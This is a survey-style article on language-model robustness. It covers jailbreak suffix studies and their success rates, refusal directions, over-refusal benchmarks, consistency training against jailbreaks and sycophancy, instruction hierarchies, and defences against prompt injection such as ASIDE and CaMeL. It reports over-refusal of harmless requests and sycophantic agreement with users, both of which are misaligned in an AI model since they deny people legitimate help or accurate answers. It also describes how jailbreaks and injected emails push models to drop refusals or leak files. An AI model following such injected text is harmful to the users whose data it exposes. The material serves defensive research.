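None of this evidence settles the question for language models. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but a nonsense string is visible and adds whole tokens. The definition of robustness depends on which changes are permitted, and small changes to pixels have no obvious equivalent in text.

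Language models are also trained differently from image classifiers. Next-word prediction needs no human labels, so it is closer to the self-supervised methods that made poor use of non-robust features. Models also learn to refuse from relatively few examples, so their refusals might have more accidental weaknesses than a classifier's distinction between cats and dogs, but only experiments on text can show whether they do.

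### Strings made from harmless data

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a harmless feature could weaken refusals. They had a model answer 1,000 harmless prompts in a point-by-point structure. In a second set, the answers were poems. They used GPT-4 to remove anything harmful. For each set, they then optimized a single suffix, text added to the end of a prompt, to make a model answer in that format.

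The researchers tested the suffixes on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that drew harmful replies, as judged by GPT-4-turbo. These suffixes were lists of numbers fed directly into the model, so an ordinary user could not type them.

| Model | Suffix for structured answers | Suffix for poems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.6% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 89.0% |
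| Vicuna-7B | 98.4% | 91.8% |

Suffixes made of real tokens were weaker but showed a similar pattern. On Llama-2-7B, the suffix for structured answers succeeded 67.8% of the time, while the suffix for poems never succeeded.

The poem suffixes reliably produced verse for harmless prompts on all four models, yet barely affected the two Llama models' refusals. Changing the format is therefore not enough to overcome a refusal, and something about structured answers must matter on those two models. Perhaps a model that has begun a numbered list tends to finish it. Zhao and colleagues did not report results for a suffix optimized on harmless answers with no common format, which would have shown how much of the effect came from optimizing for any answer at all.

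This experiment shows that a suffix can carry a harmless feature and also work as an attack, but it does not show that typical attack strings carry such features. To look for features in attack strings, the researchers optimized suffixes on 1,000 harmful requests and replies, added them to harmless prompts, and inspected the answers. Some suffixes produced a recognizable style, such as bullet points, repeated phrases or material about basic programming.

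Other suffixes produced no style that the researchers could recognize, but the researchers do not say how many. They acknowledge that these suffixes may carry features that people fail to notice. That makes the theory hard to test, because a suffix with no apparent feature would not count against it. One suffix drew harmful replies to 93.5% of harmful requests on Llama-2-7B but produced its characteristic storytelling in only about a quarter of the answers to harmless prompts, so storytelling is unlikely to be the whole reason it worked.

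The best-controlled experiment used fine-tuning instead of suffixes. None of the five models gave a harmful reply before fine-tuning. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 0.5% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 randomly chosen harmless examples, 4.9% after training on poems, and 72.7% after training on structured answers. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain GPT-4o's results, though the random examples did raise the rate to about 20% on the two Llama models. Because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the experiment is only indirect evidence of how a string affects a model with fixed weights.

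### How models process optimized prompts

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied strings that imitate ordinary prompts. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and a small model that they had trained on children's stories. For each prompt *p*, they searched for a string *s* that made the same replies probable, by minimizing

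average of log *P*(*y* | *p*) − log *P*(*y* | *s*)

over replies *y* that the model generated from *p*. The average is zero if the string and the prompt have exactly the same effect.

The strings had some structure. One that replaced a request for the web address of a book site included "books" and "URL". Nouns were the most common kind of token, and the most influential token was often a punctuation mark. Ordinary prompts also depended heavily on nouns and punctuation. But in the two models whose training text the researchers could check, the strings used more rare tokens than ordinary prompts did. A model is trained less on rare tokens, so its responses to them may be more accidental.

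Simple classifiers could distinguish the adversarial strings from ordinary prompts using only a few of the model's activations. In control tests, classifiers were close to chance at distinguishing ordinary prompts from random strings or from other ordinary prompts. The activations therefore seem to reflect something specific to optimized text.

Melamed and colleagues expected the strings to depend more on these distinctive activations than ordinary prompts do. If so, setting the activations to zero should have disrupted the strings much more than the prompts. In most layers, it disrupted both about equally, and more than removing randomly chosen activations did. This is evidence against the strings using a separate pathway that developers could switch off.

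But the search selected strings for having the same effect as an ordinary prompt, so it may have favoured strings that the model processes similarly. The researchers did not test whether strings optimized to defeat refusals also depend on the activations that ordinary prompts use.

### Transfer between requests and models

A string optimized for one request might work by coincidence, but if it also works on many others, it must affect something the requests have in common. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for this common factor in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They used GCG to generate 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests and tested each string on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

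They related the results to each model's refusal direction:

*v* = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

Earlier researchers had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless prompts and that removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured how far a string *s* pushes a request *p* away from refusal as

push = *a*(*p*) · *v* − *a*(*p* + *s*) · *v*,

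where *a* is the activation at the end of the prompt and the dot measures how far it lies along *v*.

A larger push was associated with more successful transfer on all four models. In an analysis that also included the request's own position along *v* and the string's effect in other directions, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama-2-7B and about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position mattered more. Similarity of meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a string would transfer from one to the other. This is compatible with the feature theory, because a feature such as a list format can apply to any subject.

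To test for a causal effect, Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama-3.2-1B to favour strings with a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% with the best of six settings, but fell below its original level with the two strongest settings. This is only modest evidence that push contributes to transfer, because the researchers chose the best setting after seeing the results.

There is less evidence on transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested one pair, and strings from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Llama's stronger refusals could explain the difference, since it was also harder to attack with its own strings. The result therefore doesn't rule out shared features, even though these might be expected to make strings transfer in both directions.

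*Snare* (2026) reports that strings optimized on an open model almost never worked on a version adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of weights, and vice versa. This seems to suggest that the strings exploit defects, because a light adaptation should have left many of them working if they exploited patterns that matter for ordinary text. But the adaptation was a defence against optimized strings, so it may have changed exactly what they exploit. Some strings also worked on models with other architectures, which a defect specific to one model's weights would not explain.

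### Refusal features under attack

The refusal direction shows where a successful string affects a model, but not why, since either a useful pattern or a defect could push the model away from refusal. One way to tell which is responsible would be to test whether ordinary words cause the same change inside the model.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the answer for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found "refusal features", which affected refusals across seven categories of harm, and "harm features", which were specific to a category.

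Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Recognizing harm therefore seems to help trigger a refusal, but the two are partly separate.

Yeo and colleagues then compared disguised harmful requests with openly harmful versions of the same requests. The table shows how much less active each group was in the disguised version.

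| Model | Features | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

A fall in refusal features is expected during a successful attack, because the researchers selected these features for their effect on refusals. The harm features are more informative. They fell by only 10% in Llama, which suggests that the model often still represented the harm but did not refuse. If the disguise had worked only by hiding the harm, these features should have fallen much further.

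Adding a suffix to an openly harmful request also reduced refusal features, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. These suffixes contained readable words that presented the request as fiction or satire, and in one example from Gemma, the word for fiction caused most of the reduction. Such words carry useful information in ordinary text, so this attack exploits a pattern that helps the model. Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes because GCG was ineffective on both models, so the experiment does not show whether a successful nonsense string would suppress refusal features in the same way.

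## Training a model to ignore some cues and keep others

To train a model for invariance, a developer has to choose which changes it should ignore, and a bad choice teaches the model to ignore changes that matter. A model that refused every prompt would resist every jailbreak, but it would be useless. Even a model that ignored only the word "fiction", and so resisted attacks that present a harmful request as a story, would be a poor assistant to a novelist.

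### Robust classifiers that miss real changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed how this happens in image classifiers. The usual defence trains a classifier to give the same label to every version of a picture within some distance *ε* of the original. The distance might be the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any one pixel. The defence assumes that no change within *ε* alters what the picture shows.

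Suppose that a picture of a 3 looks like a 5 to people after one change of size 3, but still looks like a 3 after a different change of size 6. If *ε* is 2, the classifier may wrongly change its label after the second change. If *ε* is 6, it has to keep the label "3" after both changes, so it mislabels the 5. No value of *ε* prevents both errors. A distance that always placed pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

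They tested this on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers could train strongly robust classifiers. For each of 100 pictures, a program found the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the first picture to resemble it. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

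When the program changed as few pixels as it could, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 pictures. The successful changes typically altered about 25 pixels. On the pictures that people now labelled differently, an ordinary classifier gave the new label 80% of the time. Five robust classifiers, not all designed for this kind of change, gave it between 27% and 58% of the time. All six had labelled 99% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

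One classifier came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of the test pictures correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the program made changes of that size, the classifier kept the original label for 96% of the pictures but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the pictures altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right even after a change that turns one digit into another.

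As Tramèr and colleagues made a classifier more robust, it missed more of these real changes. Such classifiers can still score well on ordinary tests because they use features that work only within the dataset. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number, but an 8 written with a thin pen has fewer bright pixels. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the robust classifiers miss fewer real changes, though those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

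Excessive invariance can also arise without any defence. In an earlier experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to decide which of two spheres a point lay on, one with ten times the radius of the other. The network was 100% accurate, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. They attribute this to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the right label but not for using all the information relevant to the label. They proposed an extra loss term that penalizes the network if the information it discards could still predict the label.

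### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Text has no agreed measure of distance, and a single word can decide whether a request is harmful. *Same Question, Different Words* uses the model's own loss, instead of a fixed distance, to limit how much a prompt can change. Its training method searches for the largest change to the prompt's internal representation that barely affects the loss on a good reply, then trains the model to give that reply despite the change. This improved results on the worst of several paraphrases by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. But if the model already ignores a change that matters, the method could treat that change as a harmless paraphrase and reinforce the mistake.

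Similarly, a model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. The standard test for it began with *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of 250 harmless requests written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. Several leading models of the time refused many of them. One version of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called the question "not meaningful" and didn't answer. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models reacted too strongly to particular words and phrases. Changing the system prompt altered the behaviour, but not consistently enough to solve the problem.

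According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), when developers strengthen a model's refusals of harmful requests, it often also refuses more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But the model that Ackerman and Panickssery trained against many-shot attacks refused fewer such harmless requests than before.

Over-refusal remains common in some recent systems. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-input models on harmless requests that seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Ordinary users would encounter far lower rates, because the test uses only requests chosen to provoke false refusals. The system prompt affected the rates here too, but instructions to examine requests more carefully raised refusals in some models and lowered them for certain kinds of request in others.

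Describing a legitimate setting does not necessarily reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court might run on its own computers, using prompts based on OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 harmless requests that look toxic. The models refused more often when the prompt described a legal context. Claims of legal authority could also increase refusals, and the paper cites a similar finding about explicit authorization in cybersecurity. One possible reason is that, in the examples from which models learn to refuse, such claims occur mostly in attacks. The model would then treat a claim of authority as a warning sign, even when it came from a court clerk.

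### How consistency training works

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt as it would if a misleading part were missing. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses it against jailbreaks and against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

Each training example is a pair of prompts. The "clean" prompt might be a multiple-choice question, and the "wrapped" prompt might add a remark that the user prefers one of the wrong answers. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the wrapped prompt adds text that gets the model to answer it.

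Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed, works on the output. The current model first writes a reply *y* to the clean prompt. Training then makes that reply more probable after the wrapped prompt, by minimizing

−log *p*(*y* | wrapped prompt).

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activations. It minimizes the average of

‖*h*(wrapped prompt) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(clean prompt)‖²,

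where *h* is the activation of the model in training and *h*<sub>0</sub> is that of the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Training on every token position had made the model behave erratically.

Before developing ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea without training the model. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped questions and replaced its activations with those from the clean versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement.

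Both methods use the current model's behaviour as the training target, so developers don't need a fixed set of answers that may become outdated. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, it was 89.1%.

However, consistency training also spreads any fault in the model's response to the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model had refused in their clean form. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, cites an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

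### Results on jailbreaks and harmless requests

The table shows results for two of the five models that Irpan and colleagues tested. The second column shows the share of jailbreak prompts in the ClearHarm test set that drew a harmful reply. The next two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests, first those in XSTest and then those written in the style of jailbreaks. The last column, which comes from separate training runs, shows how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

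| Model and training | Jailbreaks succeeded | XSTest requests answered | Jailbreak-style requests answered | Wrong suggestions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, original | 71.3% | 74.4% | 93.3% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5% | 75.6% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
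| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5% | 72.1% | 90.5% | 80.0% |

BCT almost eliminated these jailbreaks on both models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks. Even with only 105 of these requests, the drop in how many it answered is too large to be due to chance. The change on XSTest amounts to about ten of 86 requests and is less certain.

The false refusals probably came from the training data, in which every jailbreak pair contained a harmful request. Training therefore did not penalize the model for refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak. Developers normally prevent this by adding harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, paired with proper answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that including them would reduce false refusals. Some other BCT settings also produced fewer false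 refusals but improved safety less.

On Gemma 2 27B, ACT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 71.3% to 13.5% without measurably increasing false refusals. This is evidence that a model can become much less vulnerable to misleading text without becoming over-sensitive to style. However, ACT helped much less on the newer Gemma 3 27B, where the success rate fell from 76.4% to 56.3%.

The two methods also seem to change models in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, and ACT hardly improved the measure that BCT optimizes. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both methods at once gave about the same results as BCT alone.

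Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Their tests on harmless requests recorded only whether the model answered, so they would not detect a reply that overlooked something important in the prompt. In the sycophancy tests, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so the results don't show whether the trained models also ignored correct suggestions.

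### A test with correct and incorrect cues

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether consistency training makes a model ignore correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. The test used multiple-choice questions with cues such as "I believe the answer is B". A selective model would resist the cue when B was wrong and follow it when B was right.

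They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods. Attention consistency training (AttCT) keeps the model's attention to the question the same with and without the cue. Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. All four methods used the same 1,213 questions, with the cue always at the beginning.

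Training made the models less likely to follow the kind of cue used in training. On questions it could answer by itself, the original Gemma model switched to a wrong suggested answer 49% of the time. After training, it did so between 9% and 26% of the time, depending on the method. For Llama, the rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. The methods were less effective against five other kinds of cue, such as an argument for a wrong answer, and on average BCT did not change how often Llama followed those cues.

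To test for selectivity, Gupta and colleagues used questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong without a cue. They asked each question once with a cue for the correct answer and once with a cue for a different wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed each type of cue.

| Model and method | Correct cue, before | Correct cue, after | Wrong cue, before | Wrong cue, after |
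|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% | 6% | 57% | 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% | 9% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% | 11% | 56% | 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% | 18% | 57% | 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% | 5% | 56% | 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones in every row. The original models slightly preferred correct cues, which suggests that they partly knew the answers, but training did not strengthen this preference. The clearest exception is Gemma with RMCT. After training, it rarely followed either kind of cue, but the ratio of its odds of following a correct cue to its odds of following a wrong one was higher than before.

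Gupta and colleagues recorded predictions before their experiments, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. For example, they predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less often, and this happened in every training run. They did not plan the comparison in the table in advance, but other measures and other learning rates gave similar results.

### When the cue moves

Training was much less effective when the cue came at the end of the prompt instead of the beginning, where it had been during training. ACT and AttCT removed more than 90% of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues at the beginning, but less than 10% at the end. BCT's reduction fell from 95% to 18% on Gemma and from 72% to below zero on Llama, meaning that the trained Llama model followed wrong cues at the end more often than the original did.

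RMCT on Llama was the least affected, removing 97% of the model's tendency to follow wrong cues at the beginning and 62% at the end. RMCT also seemed fairly stable on Gemma, but that model had developed a bias toward answering D, which makes it appear to resist any cue for another letter. By a stricter count that allowed for this bias, RMCT removed only 10% of Gemma's tendency to follow wrong cues at the end.

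Training with cues in several positions made BCT work on both models when the cue came at the end of the prompt. But it halved the effect on Llama when the cue came first, and the models still lost their responsiveness to correct cues. Varying the training data can therefore fix the position problem, at least partly, but it does not make the model selective.

### The circuit that carries the cue

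Earlier work by the same researchers had identified a small group of attention heads, called a circuit, through which the cue affects the answer. Some heads attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on. The circuit already exists after pre-training.

To test whether consistency training had removed the circuit, Gupta and colleagues took the questions on which a cue still led the trained models to a wrong answer. They replaced the activations of the circuit's heads with those from the same question without a cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. In the original models, replacing the activations of the circuit's heads had corrected 82% of the errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

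The circuit therefore remained in use wherever a cue still worked. Training failed to fix these errors, so they don't show how it fixed the others. To find out, the researchers copied parts of the trained models into the originals. With ACT and AttCT, copying the attention weights from either of two blocks of layers before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the corrections, so those two methods seem to work partly by weakening the signal before it reaches the circuit.

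### Why training suppresses correct cues

Let *x* be a question and *c* a cue. Consistency training brings the model's answer to the question with the cue closer to the original model's answer without it:

*p*(answer | *x*, *c*) → *p*<sub>0</sub>(answer | *x*).

The cue does not appear on the right-hand side, so the target is the same whether the cue is correct or not. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer B a probability of 30%, and a cue for B raises this to 80%. Training pushes the probability back towards 30%. If a cue for the wrong answer C raises its probability from 20% to 70%, training pushes that back towards 20%. A model that completely ignores cues meets the target in both cases.

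Pres and colleagues describe a more extreme version of the problem. A model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly consistent, so they recommend combining a consistency objective with an ordinary one that rewards good answers. They also define a second kind of consistency, equivariance, in which a change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)).

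For instance, if *g* doubles the number of guests in a recipe request, *g*′ should double the flour. The four methods train only for invariance.

The cues in the training data were also a poor guide to the correct answer. Only 239 of the 1,213 cues, or about 20%, named it, while a cue chosen at random from four options would be right 25% of the time. If a model gives B a probability of 30% and a user suggests B, the probability should change under Bayes' rule as follows, assuming that wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the other three options.

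| Share of suggestions that are correct | Probability of B after the suggestion |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 84% |

Even a model rewarded only for correct answers would therefore have learned to give these cues little weight. In ordinary use, however, a user who suggests an answer may well be right more often than chance, and ignoring the suggestion would then make the model less accurate.

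Gupta and colleagues tried two changes to BCT's targets. In one, they adjusted the original model's answers as if the cues were reliable to a chosen degree, such as 80%. In the other, they used the correct answers to decide which targets to keep and which to change. They counted a version as selective if it reduced the models' tendency to follow correct cues by at most half as much as their tendency to follow wrong ones. Neither version met this criterion, and both mostly weakened the effect of correct and wrong cues alike. After training with the second version, Gemma followed correct cues 21% of the time and wrong ones 11% of the time on the questions used for the selectivity test, a larger relative gap than before training, but Llama showed no clear change of this kind.

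Other methods may do better at teaching a model which cues to ignore. Gupta and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. The models kept their performance when the cue was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a model trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting good advice, but that preference optimization could teach it when to accept persuasion.

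### From multiple-choice cues to refusals

These results may not apply to refusals. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are small and old, and they had to answer with a single letter. A stronger model that reasons first could work out the answer and then check the user's suggestion against it. But Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models also became less likely to agree with a correct suggestion after training with targets equivalent to BCT's.

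The difference in the kind of cue matters more. "I believe the answer is B" contains no evidence that B is right, so a model that can't otherwise determine the answer has little basis for deciding whether to follow it. A harmful request usually contains the evidence the model needs. Someone who asks for a bomb recipe inside a story is still asking for one, so a model can learn to ignore the story without ignoring the request. ACT's results on Gemma 2 27B are consistent with this. The circuit that carries a suggested letter to the answer may also play no part in refusals.

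A user's claim about their situation, such as that they are locked out, is more like a multiple-choice cue, because the model usually can't check it. If developers trained the model to respond as if such claims were missing, we would expect true claims to lose as much influence as false ones. The tests by Irpan and colleagues don't cover this, because their harmless requests were harmless whatever the user's situation.

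## Keeping decisions out of reach of wording

Developers can protect a language model by letting something other than the text settle certain decisions, such as who receives a file. Similarly, a bank that telephones a customer before a large payment doesn't need its clerks to become better at spotting forgeries. The model can still respond to jargon, tone and claims about the writer's situation, but a stranger can't use them to change those decisions.

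### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt ranked highest, followed by the user's messages and then by web pages and other tool outputs. When two instructions conflicted, the model was supposed to follow the higher-ranking one.

When instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to give the reply it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Consistency training uses the same kind of target. Training only on conflicting instructions could have taught the model to ignore its users, so the researchers added examples with compatible instructions. They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts at different priority levels, and trained the model to follow all of them. For example,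 a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data, including jailbreaks. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still work on their trained models, and the results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long obsolete. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the ranking to five levels.

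### Different embeddings for instructions and data

An ordinary model converts the word "forward" into the same list of numbers, called its embedding, whether the word comes from the user or from a stranger's email. Special markers show where each part of the prompt begins, but the model has to learn to use them, and Chen and colleagues note that attackers can put fake markers in untrusted text.

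Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built the distinction into the embeddings. The software around the model labels each token as instruction or data according to its source. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, ASIDE takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 90 degrees, for example, gives (−1, 3). Rotation preserves the relations between embeddings, so the model can reuse what it has learned about each word. An attacker can choose the words of an email but can't control whether the software rotates their embeddings.

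The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. For comparison, they gave the same training to unmodified versions that had special markers and a prompt explaining which part was data. They then placed an unrelated instruction either among the user's instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction only in the first case. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness on most models.

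Protection against prompt injection improved less evenly. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test, but only from 45% to 36% on another, where Llama 2 7B became slightly more vulnerable. When the researchers gave the injected text ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones, the models followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation seems to cause some of the resistance.

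With ASIDE, the attacker cannot change the label, but the model still reads the injected text and can act on it. The software also has to know the role of every token. This is easy for an email program that fetches messages itself, but harder for a chatbot whose user pastes an email into a question. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the roles were clear.

### A control input that text cannot change

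In the mixture formula, whoever writes the text *x* influences the context *c* that the model infers, and through it the reply. If the model receives *c* separately, its prediction becomes *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), and it no longer has to infer *c* from the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, used this reasoning to design two models, Mancelle-400M and Mancelle-3B, which they trained from scratch with a separate control input. Training the larger model involved the following steps:

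1. They divided the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. They used another model, Gemma 3 4B, and a sparse autoencoder to find the features of each segment. After discarding poor features and grouping similar ones, they had 844 units, each with a short description.
3. For each segment, they listed up to 48 units that were active and up to 48 that were not. This list was the control signal.
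4. A network called the feature encoder processed the list. A second network, the decoder, predicted the text and could read the encoder's output at every layer. The connection ran one way, so the text could not alter the encoder's representation of the signal.
5. At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in a continuation from elsewhere in the training data. The preceding text was then a poor guide to what came next, which encouraged the decoder to rely on the signal.
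6. They also trained the decoder to predict the units of the next segment, so that the model could produce its own signal when writing.

An operator steers the finished model by blending its predicted signal with a signal for a chosen concept, calculated from examples or a one-sentence description.

The sixth step leaves an attacker an indirect route, because the text affects the model's predictions, which become part of the signal for the next segment. Castillo and colleagues accept that someone could exploit this but expect it to require access to the model's internals. Only the operator's part of the signal is fully independent of the text.

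### How well the steering survives attack

Castillo and colleagues tested the models by steering them towards a concept, such as connections in electrical circuits, while asking them to do something unrelated. A judge model scored the presence of the concept in each reply from 0 to 2. Attackers then added text to the prompt to make the concept disappear from the replies.

The best-controlled comparison used the smaller model, Mancelle-400M, which has 412 million parameters. The researchers trained an ordinary decoder with 399 million parameters on the same data. After attacks on the prompt, Mancelle-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83, even with the steering method that held up best.

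Mancelle-3B had no equally close match, so the table compares it with Pythia-2.8B, which the researchers trained to follow a concept named in the prompt, and with Qwen2.5-3B, which only received an instruction. In the first attack, a language model wrote and revised the added text. In the second, the attacker optimized numbers fed directly into the model, which an ordinary user could not do. The scores before the attacks cover 100 concepts, and the attacks used 50 of these.

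| Model | Score before attack | Share kept after written attack | Score after optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control input | 1.31 | 92% | 1.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow the prompt | 1.61 | 85% | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 1.19 | 26% | at most 0.60 |

The trained Pythia model expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B before any attack. If the percentages apply to the scores in the table, it also scored higher after the written attack, at about 1.4 to 1.2. The separate input helped more clearly against stronger attackers. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning removed 21 of 47 concepts from the Pythia model but only 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B. Mancelle-3B lost most of its advantage when attackers could change its internal activations directly.

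These experiments tested whether a concept stayed in the reply, not whether a model kept refusing harmful requests or ignored injected instructions. Refusal might be harder to maintain than a concept, and the 844 units may not include any that could control it.

Both models are also small and weak. Mancelle-3B answered 35.0% of the questions correctly on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, compared with 38.6% for a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and 57.0% for Qwen2.5-3B. Castillo and colleagues blame the gap with Pythia on having repeated their training data nearly ten times. They repeated it partly because labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pre-training. The results don't show whether the method would keep its advantage in a much larger model.

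### A permission rule for an email assistant

Developers can also leave the model alone and restrict what the software around it will do. Suppose that Maria's assistant can read her email, open her files and send messages. A stranger writes to her, asking the assistant to forward the company's salary file to an outside address. The software has one rule:

send(*file*, *recipient*) only if *recipient* is in readers(*file*)

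Here readers(*file*) is a list that the company keeps. The stranger might completely fool the assistant by asking politely, posing as the finance director or writing in verse. But when the assistant tries to send the file, the software looks up the address, does not find it on the list, and blocks the transfer. Like other rule-based checkers, the software inspects only certain fields, which do not include the wording of the email.

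The rule has to cover the contents of the file too, or the assistant could paste the salaries into an ordinary message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can still get sensitive data out in a plausible-looking message. The software therefore has to track where each piece of data came from.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) does this with two language models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and when. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can summarize it, but has no access to tools that take actions. The software runs the program, tracks the source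 of each value and checks the rules before every use of a tool.

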